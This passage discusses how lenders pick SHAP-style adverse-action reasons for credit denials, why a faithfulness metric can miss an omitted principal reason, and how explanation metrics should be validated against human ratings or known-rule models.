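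Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons a lender gives for denying credit. It groups related facts into factors, uses a calculation like SHAP's to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and reports the factors with the largest scores. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports some of these choices and leaves others open. The official interpretation does not prescribe a single method. Its examples compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed, and the choice of comparison can change the reasons.

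A letter that leaves out the principal reason can still score 100% on the metric for citing only causes that matter. An American lender therefore could not use that score alone to show that its letters comply with the rules. It would also need a score for omissions.

When a computed score disagrees with people's ratings, the right standard also depends on what the metric is meant to measure. Human ratings are the right standard for a metric meant to forecast what people will like. Liedeker and colleagues' results count against using sparsity for that purpose, but not against using it to measure how many facts a person would have to change. Claims about faithfulness are better tested on a model with a known rule than against people's opinions. If the claim is that people understand the model, they should be tested on it, and Baer and colleagues' results suggest asking them both to predict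 its output and to describe its rule.
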